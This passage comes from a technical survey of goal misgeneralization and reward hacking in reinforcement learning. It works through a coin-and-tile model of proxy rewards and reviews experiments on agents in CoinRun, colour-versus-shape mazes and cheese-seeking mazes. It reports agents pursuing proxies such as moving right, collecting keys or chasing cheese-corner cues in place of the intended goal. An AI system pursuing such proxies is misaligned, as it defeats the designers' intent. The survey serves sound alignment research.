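| 0.5 | any division | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% | over 99.999% | 98.8% | 90% |

The agent divides its effort in the same proportions as the reward only when returns are logarithmic. In the other columns, the feature with the larger share of the reward gets an even larger share of the effort, and the imbalance grows as returns get closer to linear.

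### Why behavior changes in jumps

Each plan yields a discounted amount of coins, G, and of tiles, P. A plan's learned reward is aG + (1 − a)P, which is a straight line when plotted against a. The agent follows the plan whose line is highest, so as a rises, it keeps the same plan until another plan's line crosses above it.

Suppose the agent can choose three coins, three tiles, or two coins and two tiles. If a is the coin's share of the weight, these options are worth 3a, 3(1 − a) and 2. The agent takes the three tiles when a is below 1/3, the mixed option when a is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the three coins when a is above 2/3. It therefore behaves the same way at 0.35 and 0.65, but raising a from 0.32 to 0.34 increases the number of coins it takes from zero to two.

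If the mixed option has only one coin and one tile, it is always worth 1, while the better of the other two is worth at least 1.5, so the agent never chooses the mixed option, however it divides the weight between coins and tiles. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example, in which the owner of mining equipment prefers a site with two minerals, but no weighted sum of the minerals ranks that site first. The plans that are best for at least one set of weights form what the survey calls the convex hull. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) adds that a set with a best plan for every possible weighting can be much smaller than the set of all plans that might be optimal.

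*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes the jumps geometrically. In a finite environment, it represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. These lists of frequencies fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, and the reward is a linear function on it. A linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner. Turning the reward slightly usually leaves the maximum at the same corner, but at a critical angle the best policy moves to another corner. Square-root returns curve the boundary of the attainable outcomes, so the best point moves smoothly as *a* changes.

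A higher a never reduces the number of coins that the agent collects. The exchange rate also determines when each kind of behavior occurs:

- The agent follows the plan with the most tiles if every other plan gains fewer than (1 − a)/a coins for each tile it gives up.
- It follows the plan with the most coins if every other plan gains fewer than a/(1 − a) tiles for each coin it gives up.
- It pursues a mixture if some intermediate plan is worth more than both of these.

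The agent can therefore choose coins even when the coin's share of the weight is small. At a = 0.1, ten bare coins are worth 1 and an empty tile is worth 0.9, so the agent takes the coins.

### Even trades

Some choices trade one tile for one coin. For example, a lever might open a room with a coin and close off a room with a tile. Pulling it changes the agent's reward by a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, which is zero at a = 0.5. An agent that weights coins and tiles equally is therefore indifferent to the lever, although the designer wants the agent to pull it.

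Every minimum-norm solution leaves the agent indifferent to some exchange between coins and tiles, because its weights are perpendicular to the unconstrained direction. At scale s, the agent values one tile of the usual size the same as s² coins. With s = 3, it would give up eight coins for a tile and be indifferent about giving up nine.

When two actions tie for best, the learned reward does not determine which one the agent takes. The choice may depend on a rounding error or on which action the software lists first. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward where the best action is unique, but can jump at a tie. The proof starts from a reward that makes two actions equally good and adds an arbitrarily small bonus to one, making it the only best action. The values of actions do not jump, because a change in the reward changes them by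 at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.95, that limit is 20 times the change in the reward.

Ties may be common in language models, because many different responses can earn nearly the same reward. Xu suggests that designers could use this sensitivity by adding small rewards that break ties. In the coin rooms, an extra reward of 0.01 per coin would make an agent with a = 0.5 pull the lever every time, while an agent with a = 0.1 would need more than 0.8.

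### Noisy choice

Actual agents often choose with some randomness. A common model makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by a temperature T, so a higher temperature means more randomness. For a bare coin and an empty tile at the same distance, the probability of choosing the coin is

1/(1 + e^(−(2a − 1)/T)).

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model of human raters, which, as Zhu and colleagues note, can also include a temperature.

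| Coin's share a | Chooses the coin, T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 0.03% | about 0% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 12% | about 0% |
| 0.49 | 49.5% | 45% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 99.97% | about 100% |

At a = 0.5, the choice is random at every temperature. Noise replaces the jump with a gradual change, which is steeper at lower temperatures. Xu proves more generally that a bonus for randomness during training makes the policy change continuously with the reward. But the agent also makes more mistakes. At T = 1, an agent with a = 0.9 still chooses the tile 31% of the time.

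The frequency of a choice is not enough to determine the shares, because noisy behavior can look like a mixed goal. An agent that takes the coin 31% of the time might have a = 0.1 and T = 1, or a = 0.4 and T = 0.25. To tell these apart, an observer needs either an independent estimate of the temperature or other choices, such as ones that vary the distance or the number of coins.

### Proxies larger than in training

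In training, each coin came with one tile of the usual size. Suppose the agent later finds empty tiles ten times as large, while each coin still counts as one. A linear model multiplies a feature by the same weight at any size, so each large tile is worth 10(1 − a).

With an even split, the tile is worth 5 and the coin 0.5, so the coin would have to be at least 45 steps nearer for the agent to choose it. Even when the coin's share, a, is 0.9, the tile is worth 1 and the coin 0.9. The agent prefers a coin at the same distance only if the coin's share exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If the proxy can grow by a factor of k, this threshold is k/(k + 1).

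A coin on its usual tile is worth 1 for every value of a, so an agent with a below 0.9 also leaves it for the large empty tile, even though the agent earned a perfect score in training by going to coins on their usual tile.

A more capable agent can do worse in such cases. Suppose an agent with an even split can do nothing, take a coin on its usual tile, or take an empty tile 2.2 times the usual size. These options are worth 0, 1 and 1.1. An agent that chooses completely at random gets the coin 33% of the time. Under the noisy choice model, this rises to 42% at T = 0.5, then falls to 27% at T = 0.1 and below 1% at T = 0.02. At first, reducing the noise mainly makes the agent less likely to do nothing. As the noise falls further, the agent also chooses the larger empty tile over the coin more reliably.

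Karwowski and colleagues study this rise and fall as a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They generated small environments with pairs of true and proxy rewards, and increased how strongly the agent optimized the proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, and was more likely to fall when the two rewards were less similar.

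### Planning for the worst case

So far the agent has assumed one division of the reward between goal and proxy. It could instead keep every reward function that fits the training data and choose the plan whose worst-case reward across them is highest. Maximizing expected reward would not protect against the worst case in this way, because it is the same as maximizing the average of those reward functions, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out. If the agent considers every a between 0 and 1 equally likely, the average is a = 0.5, and it acts as if the reward were split evenly.

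A worst-case agent evaluates an outcome with g coins and p tiles by the lowest value that ag + (1 − a)p can take. The lowest value occurs at a = 0 or a = 1, so it is the smaller of g and p.

| Outcome | Reward with an even split | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coin on its tile | 1 | 1 |
| Bare coin | 0.5 | 0 |
| Empty tile | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three coins and one tile | 2 | 1 |
| Ten bare coins | 5 | 0 |
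| Empty tile of ten times the usual size | 5 | 0 |

The agent values only outcomes that include both features, so it has no reason to seek out large empty tiles. Offered three coins, three tiles, or one of each, it takes one of each, which no agent with fixed shares would do. With linear returns, it divides its effort equally between coins and tiles. It is indifferent between a bare coin and an empty tile, and would not collect either one alone.

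These results depend on limiting a to values between 0 and 1. The weights (−99, 100) also fit the training data, but they give a coin without a tile a reward of −99. If the agent considered all weights that fit, the worst-case reward would have no lower bound for any outcome with unequal amounts of coin and tile, and the agent would refuse everything outside the span of its training examples.

An agent that chooses between a bare coin and an empty tile with equal probability gets an average reward of 0.5 for every a. If the agent applies the worst case to this average instead of to each single outcome, it prefers the gamble to doing nothing.

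### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. If two rewards would have led to the same behavior in that environment, their method assigns them equal probability, whichever one the designer wrote.

One experiment in "Inverse Reward Design" closely resembles the coin rooms. A simulated robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target, using two sensors to identify the terrain. The sensors always agree in training. The test grid also contains lava, which one sensor reads as the target and the other reads as grass. A robot that follows the written reward literally may head for the lava if it is closer than the target. A robot that considers other rewards the designer may have intended, and plans for the worst case, goes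 to the target, on which both sensors agree. Across the paper's experiments, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than the literal ones.

The method also worked when the robot had no feature for lava and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. It worked less well when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The labels are not a linear function of the raw numbers, so it was harder for the robot to find a linear reward that explained the intended behavior in training.

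Two choices affect how a worst-case agent behaves. One is whether it finds the worst reward for the whole path or separately for each step. Suppose an agent collects a bare coin and later an empty tile. For the whole path, the reward is a + (1 − a) = 1 whatever the value of a. Step by step, the worst case is a = 0 for the coin and a = 1 for the tile, so the total is zero. The step-by-step version is more cautious, and it was more reliable in experiments, possibly because the robot considered only a sample of possible rewards. The whole-path version works only if a single sampled reward penalizes every dangerous kind of terrain.

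The other choice is the reference point. If an agent measures outcomes relative to an empty tile, exchanging the tile for a coin changes its reward by 2a − 1, which is −1 in the worst case, so it keeps the tile. If it measures them relative to a bare coin, it keeps the coin for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average features from training as the reference. One possible reason, based on the coin model, is that every fitting reward gives a coin on its tile the same value, so using that as the reference lowers every outcome's worst case by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

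### Pessimism about learned rewards

Zhu and colleagues apply a similar idea to rewards learned from comparisons. They construct a set of weights that are plausible given the data and evaluate each policy by the weights in that set that give it the lowest reward. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the estimated reward, with a larger penalty for features that the comparisons cover poorly.

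If all comparisons are between rooms that differ by one coin on its tile, the penalty is small for another coin on its tile and large for a bare coin or an empty tile. With a regularization constant of 0.01 and an empty room as the reference, the penalty for a bare coin is about seven times that for a coin on its tile. If the constant shrinks as more comparisons arrive, the penalty for a coin on its tile approaches zero, but the penalty for a bare coin does not, because the comparisons provide no information about how to divide the weight between coin and tile.

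Zhu and colleagues construct a choice among four actions and prove that an agent that trusts the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has, while a pessimistic agent's loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. However, this guarantee is useful only if the data cover the features that the best policy would produce. Comparisons of coins on tiles do not cover a policy of collecting bare coins, so pessimism keeps the agent from chasing empty tiles but does not teach it to collect bare coins.

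They also suggest that their analysis helps explain why developers commonly penalize a language model during training for moving too far from its original behavior. The penalty keeps the model close to responses for which the learned reward is more reliable.

### Robust optimization with correlated proxies

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy in the situations that a reference policy visits. They train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards, and show that this amounts to maximizing

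r E − √(1 − r²) × √(D − E²).

Here E is the agent's average proxy reward, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and D measures how far the agent's behavior departs from that policy. The coefficient on D is about 2.3 times the coefficient on E at r = 0.4, but only about 0.5 times at r = 0.9, so the agent stays closer to the reference policy when the proxy is less reliable.

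A perfectly correlated proxy can still be unsafe. The penalty disappears at r = 1, but the formula applies only to policies that stay within situations the reference policy visits. If the reference policy has only encountered tiles with coins, the correlation places no limit on the true reward of an empty tile, which can be arbitrarily low.

In the experiments, an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy still produced agents that visited situations the reference policy had not. The network meant to detect such departures had not been trained for long enough, and training it more thoroughly reduced the visits.

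Liu and colleagues tested their approach on simulated traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control, a tomato-watering game and a language model. Their agents had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. A second version of the approach assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights, much like limiting a to values between 0 and 1. This makes the worst case less extreme, but the agent performed worse when the researchers evaluated it with features missing from its training.

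### The cost of caution

An agent that plans for the worst case can miss out on a large amount of true reward. In the coin rooms, the designer prefers ten bare coins to one coin on a tile, but the worst-case agent takes the single coin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

Karwowski and colleagues' method stops training once further optimization of the proxy could reduce the true reward, given a limit on how different the two rewards might be. In simulated environments, it prevented this drop in every experiment but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

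A worst-case agent may also keep pursuing the proxy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives an example that applies directly to coins and tiles. Suppose an agent can take either four coins and four tiles or five tiles alone. If it already has three of each, the first option is better because it ends with seven of each. If it has five coins and no tiles, the first option leaves it with nine coins and four tiles, for a worst-case reward of 4. The second leaves it with five of each, for a worst-case reward of 5, so the agent gives up four coins to get one more tile.

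A less cautious alternative is to minimize regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. The agent chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret over all values of a. Ten bare coins have a worst-case regret of 1, which occurs if only tiles matter. One coin on its tile has a worst-case regret of 9, which occurs if only coins matter, so the agent takes the ten coins. By the same calculation, it would also take an empty tile ten times the usual size over a coin on its tile. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret for a different purpose, to select the levels on which an agent trains.

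An agent that keeps track of several possible rewards can also ask for help when those rewards favor different actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect this to be essential for dealing with badly specified goals, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the reward as the ambiguity becomes relevant.

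## Tests on trained reinforcement learning agents

So far we have assumed that the agent's reward is linear. With a trained network, researchers have to infer from its choices which of three descriptions fits. If the agent splits weight additively between the features, each feature adds a fixed amount to an object's appeal, and the agent tends to choose the object with the larger total. If it has learned a single goal, the other feature should have no influence. If what it pursues depends on its surroundings, no fixed set of weights will describe it.

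Brown and Young ran the most thorough test, published in May 2026. They trained 298 agents and derived a model of the agents' preferences that nearly matches the scale formula for the coin and the tile.

### Objects with a color and a shape

The agents moved through small mazes on an 8 × 8 grid, which they saw as images. Reaching the goal object earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Every other step gave a reward of −0.1, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. The goal object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. It stayed the same throughout a stage of training, so its color and shape were perfectly correlated, like the coin and its tile. An agent trained on red crosses, for example, never saw a red goal of another shape or a cross of another color.

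Twelve agents trained on one object each. Another 96 were copies of these agents that then trained on a second object. The other 190 agents also encountered a distractor, an object that gave no reward, during at least part of their training.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a new color (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond), which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. They didn't designate color or shape as the intended goal, so the experiment measures how training divides value between the two features, and valuing either one doesn't count as a mistake.

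### The latent policy gradient model

The model describes an object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each color and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw,

where w is a list of ten numbers that change during training and S is a ten-by-ten matrix that is the same for every agent. Brown and Young call S the saliency matrix. Its diagonal entries act as scales, and a feature with a larger entry gains value faster. The entries off the diagonal let training on one feature change the value of another. Faced with a single object, the agent reaches it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). With two objects, the chances of reaching the first, the second and neither are in the ratio e^(v₁) to e^(v₂) to 1.

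The model simulates the agent's training rather than fitting w to the agent's choices. All entries of w start at the same value w₀, and gradient ascent then raises the sum of the probability of reaching the training object and τ times the entropy of that probability. Entropy measures randomness, so adding it keeps v from growing without limit. The simulated training settles where v = 1/τ, which plays the same role as the score of 1 in the coin rooms.

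To see how training divides the value, write x = Sᵀφ for the scaled features of the training object, so that v = x · w. If there is no distractor, the gradient is always a multiple of x, so the weights end where gradient descent ends in the coin rooms, with x in place of (1, s) and 1/τ in place of 1:

w₀ + (1/τ − x · w₀) x/|x|²,

where w₀ now stands for the whole list of starting values. This is the nearest point to the start that satisfies the training condition, which is why the paper describes training as a projection. When the weights start at zero, it is the minimum-norm solution in the scaled features. If S had no entries off the diagonal, and its scales were s_c for the object's color and s_h for its shape, color would get s_c²/(s_c² + s_h²) of the value.

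With the full matrix and a start at zero, an agent trained on φ gives another object φ′ a value of

(1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ)/(φ · SSᵀφ).

Only the product SSᵀ matters here. Its diagonal entries are the counterparts of the squared scales.

### Red crosses and red diamonds

Brown and Young fitted S to the choices of all 298 agents. These are the entries of SSᵀ for three of the features:

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
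|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.414 | 0.352 |
| Cross | −0.414 | 8.882 | −0.792 |
| Diamond | 0.352 | −0.792 | 3.500 |

In an agent trained on red crosses, with its weights starting at zero, red contributes 4.516 − 0.414 = 4.102 and cross contributes 8.882 − 0.414 = 8.468. Red's share of the 12.570 total is therefore 0.33, and cross's is 0.67. Red is the stronger feature in an agent trained on red diamonds, where it contributes 4.868 and diamond contributes 3.852, for shares of 0.56 and 0.44.

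The trained agents showed this reversal. The red-cross agent strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the red-diamond agent strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, probably because the maze walls are also black. By the same calculation, an agent trained on black crosses assigns only 13% of the value to black.

The match is less exact than these shares suggest. Every object has exactly one color and one shape, so adding 0.1 to the value of every color and subtracting 0.1 from the value of every shape changes no choice. Only comparisons between whole objects can therefore test the model. The fitted starting value is also −0.372 rather than zero, which makes an untrained agent slightly averse to everything. With that starting value and training run to convergence, the model predicts an 86% chance that the red-cross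 agent prefers a cross of another color to a red object of another shape, at the average difference in value between such objects. For the red-diamond agent, it predicts a 53% chance of preferring a red object of another shape to a diamond of another color. The model gets the direction right in both cases, but it predicts nearly a tie in the second, where the paper reports a strong preference.

The red-diamond agent wasn't quite indifferent to diamonds, as it should have been if each agent had learned only its most salient feature. Learning a single goal in this way would otherwise explain the reversal, since cross ranks above red in salience and red ranks above diamond.

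### A second stage of training

The projection formula also predicts what happens when an agent trains on a second object, because each stage starts with the weights from the end of the previous one. The following values, from the table above, assume that the weights start at zero and that each agent's latest training object has a total value of 1.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
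| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The third row shows blocking, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Red already has value when the second stage begins, so the cross ends at 0.25 instead of 0.67. Brown and Young observed blocking in an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses. It valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses, and its preference for red grew stronger. The same happened across the two-stage agents whenever the two objects shared a feature. The paper also relates this effect to gradient starvation.

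Diamond keeps nearly all its value in the third row because the second stage contains no diamonds and so barely changes their weight. Likewise, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. By the formula, blue falls only from 0.58 to 0.52 and diamond from 0.42 to 0.39. Agents also pursued more of the test objects when their training had included more distinct features.

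The last two rows differ only in the order of training, yet the value of a cross is 0.25 in one and 0.58 in the other. The paper reports that agents often valued crosses much less when crosses came second, if the two objects shared a feature. Order made little difference when they did not share one.

This persistence is discouraging for designers who hope to remove an unwanted preference by retraining the agent. If the old proxy never appears in the second stage of training, that stage won't train the agent to stop valuing it.

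### How well the additive model fits

Brown and Young measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They compared their model with simpler versions and with two lower bounds, which they got by fitting values directly to each agent's choices instead of predicting the values from its training.

| Method | Fitted numbers | Loss |
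|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0 | 0.368 |
| Only the last stage of training counts | 57 | 0.204 |
| No effects between features (S diagonal) | 12 | 0.177 |
| Full model | 57 | 0.151 |
| Best additive values for each agent | 2,980 | 0.125 |
| Best separate score for each object and agent | 7,152 | 0.092 |

The model with a diagonal S is the closest counterpart of the coin model, since each feature has only one scale. With 12 fitted numbers for 298 agents, it achieves about 79% of the largest improvement over equal chances that any additive model could achieve. The full model achieves 89%.

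Comparing the two lower bounds tests whether values are additive. In an additive model, the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of cross, while a model with a separate score for each object can give it any value. Allowing separate scores lowers the loss from 0.125 to 0.092, so additive values capture about 88% of what a fixed score per object can explain. The rest would come from combinations, such as an agent liking red crosses more than its separate preferences for red and for crosses would predict.

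A loss of 0.092 is still well above the 0.01 or so that random variation should produce with 100 mazes per pair. The agents' choices therefore depend partly on something other than a fixed score for each object, perhaps on which other object is present. Any such dependence on context explains much less of their behavior than the additive part does.

The full model correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 87.7% of the pairs where the agent had a clear preference. The figure drops to 79.0% when the researchers discard episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescale the rest. Rescaling can't change which object the agent reached more often, so the figure probably drops because rescaling makes small differences look like clear preferences in pairs where the agent rarely reached either object.

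The model also predicted the choices of agents it had not been fitted to. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the loss was 0.153, close to the 0.151 for the model fitted to all the data. When they fitted S only to agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two, the loss was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal chances. A model fitted to agents trained without distractors predicted those trained with them about as well as the model fitted the data overall, with a loss of 0.154. The order of the stages has a real effect but accounts for little of the variation between agents, since a version of the model that ignores order had a loss of 0.153 on the full data.

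Each agent in these tests had a single random seed, so a strong preference in one agent may be partly luck. All the agents were convolutional networks, a type of image-processing network that earlier research had found to favor shape over color, and all were trained with the same algorithm in the same kind of maze. The most important limit for a designer is that Brown and Young obtained S from the agents' behavior after training, which is what a designer would want to predict. They showed that a single set of scales can account for many agents with different histories, but nobody has shown how to find those scales before testing any agents.

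### CoinRun

In the earlier experiments, one feature was the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which in training always lay at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agents reached it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

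The agents behaved almost as if they had learned only the goal "move right" and gave the coin no weight. But they missed the coin slightly less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so it seems to have had some influence on them. A small share of the weight on the coin would explain this if the agents chose their actions with some randomness.

The choice thresholds worked out for the coin and the tile show why CoinRun can't measure the coin's share of the weight well. The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.999, so delay reduces the value of a reward very little. If touching the coin ends the level, as it did in training, a perfect planner with a coin share of 0.4 would skip the coin unless the end of the level were more than about 405 steps farther away. Within that distance, it would behave the same as a planner that gave coins no value.

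Langosco and colleagues also tested the agent's critic, the part that estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The critic is more like a linear reward model than the actor, which chooses actions, because the critic learns by fitting numbers to observed rewards. They showed it 950 images from different points in the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no measurable difference. The coin's share of the weight could be exactly zero, but the test might have missed a small share. Under the scale formula, the coin would get only 1% if the wall were ten times as salient.

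The critic assigned high value to being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent passed through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Coin, wall and rightward movement had been perfectly correlated in training, and the actor and critic divided the credit among them differently. An additive split could describe either part, but each would need its own set of weights.

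Placing the coin in random positions in just 2% of the training levels made the agents miss it far less often in the tests, and larger fractions helped more. These levels are separating examples. Methods that select levels by regret, such as the minimax-regret training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, are meant to make better use of them.

Another game from the same paper gives clearer evidence that an agent can assign a fixed value to a proxy. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held. It behaved as if every key had the same value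 however many it carried, whereas an agent that adapted to the situation would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough.

### Color against shape

Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment much like Brown and Young's. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving aside cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It appeared to have learned color rather than shape.

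Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this interpretation. The game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made lines disappear about half of the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so the agent often had no visible line to choose. They built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes and clearly visible objects, which also cut the training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. This let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

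Researchers trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

The explanation is that each image consists of a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. A yellow line is therefore visible in two channels, and an agent can learn to find it through either. The color yellow, which people would call one feature, was two perfectly correlated features for the agent. On a plain black background, where both channels show the line equally well, about as many agents preferred a red line as preferred a green one, and many had no strong preference.

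An additive split accounts for much of this. Let R, G and L be the weights on the red channel, the green channel and the line shape, and suppose the gem's shape has no weight. The agent prefers the yellow gem to a red line if G is greater than L, and a green line to the gem if L is greater than R. One unusual agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which fits an additive split if L is greater than G and G is greater than R. Ramanauskas and Şimşek similarly suggest that this agent detected shape and also had a weaker preference for green.

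A single learned goal can explain how some of the other agents behave. An agent that looks only for a line in the green channel would prefer a green line to a gem and would not see a red line. This goal combines color and shape, so a model with separate weights for each can only approximate it.

The researchers also checked whether agents that preferred green lines to red ones tended to prefer the gem to the red line. Both preferences should increase with G. The first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second, less than the researchers had expected. In the additive model, the two preferences would be almost perfectly correlated only if the line shape had about the same weight in every agent.

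The variation between seeds is harder to reconcile with the minimum-norm solution, which is the same whenever the starting weights are small. The two-layer calculation fits better, because in it tiny initial differences can decide the outcome between features of equal scale. The red and green channels of a yellow line on a black background have equal scale. Nobody has tested this explanation on these agents, and the seed also changed the mazes they trained in.

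Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one agent was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who trained even a hundred agents would probably have missed this behavior. This is also a reason for caution about Brown and Young's individual agents, since they trained only one per history.

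### Mixtures and context

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) report that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that it was often impossible to explain why an agent chose one over another. They propose that subtle details of the environment determine the choice, acting as an unintended instruction. A mixture alone doesn't support this proposal over an additive split, since noisy choices with fixed shares can produce the same pattern. With fixed shares, the choice should depend on how much of each feature is available and how far away it is. If Dorn and colleagues are right, it should also depend on details that don't affect reward.

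*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* studies a network, trained by Langosco and colleagues, that controls a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. The correlation between cheese and corner was strong but imperfect, because a mouse that reached the corner region still had to find the cheese within it. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

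The researchers collected 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner divide, and tried to predict which way the mouse would go. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The choice is therefore not simply random, and a single learned goal can't explain it, since the same network pursues both the cheese and the corner.

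Whether fixed shares can explain it depends on which distances matter. The blog post that first presented *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports a similar analysis with four factors:

| Factor | Effect on choosing the cheese | Expected with fixed shares? |
|---|---|---|
| More steps from the fork to the cheese | Less likely | Yes |
| Fork farther from the corner in a straight line | More likely | Yes, if a distant corner is worth less |
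| Cheese farther from the corner in a straight line | Less likely | Yes, if being near the corner has some value |
| Fork farther from the cheese in a straight line | Less likely | No |

The researchers had not expected the second effect, and it reverses when they leave out the other factors, so it is weak support for any account. The last effect is the most informative. Suppose two pieces of cheese are both 20 steps away, but one is just behind a wall and the other is across the maze. An agent that plans with fixed values should treat them alike. This network was more likely to go to the one that was closer in a straight line, although it sees the whole maze at once. The training discount factor of 0.999 raises a further difficulty. Fifty extra steps reduce a reward by only 5%, so an agent that planned with that discount would hardly respond to distance.

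The strongest of the four factors was the distance between the cheese and the corner. Fixed shares can account for its effect, as the table shows, but so can a response to cheese that depends on context. In training, the mouse had only needed to notice cheese near the corner, so the network may have learned to respond to it there. The blog post favors this kind of explanation. It also withdraws an earlier description of the mouse's goals as some combination of cheese and corner, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither.

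The network's internal activity looks more additive than its behavior. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activity of these channels with activity from other mazes, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. They also recorded how the network's activity changes when cheese is present, and subtracted that difference while the mouse was moving. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Adding a similar adjustment for the corner made the mouse more likely to head there, and applying both adjustments at once produced both effects, as expected if the two attractions contributed separately. But adding the cheese adjustment or subtracting the corner one did nothing, whereas a pair of adjustable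 weights would respond in both directions.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, extends this work to an agent that needs up to three keys to reach a gem. In training, it always had to collect the keys in the order blue, green, red. In a maze with no locks, where it could go directly to any key, it still collected the blue key first 93% of the time. This order would result from either fixed values that rank blue above green and green above red, or a network that tracks progress through the game and looks for whatever usually comes next.

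The thesis supports the second possibility. The same channels responded to all the keys, but at different levels, and their activity rose each time the agent collected one. When the researcher raised the activity of a whole layer by a constant, which roughly imitates a later stage of the game, the agent switched to going for the green key first 94% of the time. However, this account doesn't explain why lowering the activity sent the agent to the red key in up to 52% of trials. Changes of this size can also push a network into states it never reaches on its own.

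## Nearly perfect correlation and training examples that separate the two

In most real training sets, the goal or the proxy occasionally occurs without the other. Suppose half of the training rooms contain a coin, half contain a tile, and one room in 200 contains only one of the two objects. Each feature is +1 when its object is present and −1 when it is absent, so both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a fraction q of the rooms contains only one of the objects, the correlation between the features is r = 1 − 2q. Here q is 0.5%, so r = 0.99. The score equals g in every room, and the intended weights (1, 0) are now the only exact fit.

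A ridge penalty keeps the weights away from that fit. The averages of g² and p² are both 1, and the average of gp is r. Setting the derivatives of the penalized loss to zero gives

w_g + r w_p − 1 + λ w_g = 0
r w_g + w_p − r + λ w_p = 0.

Adding the two equations gives the sum of the weights, and subtracting them gives the difference:

w_g + w_p = (1 + r)/(1 + r + λ)
w_g − w_p = (1 − r)/(1 − r + λ).

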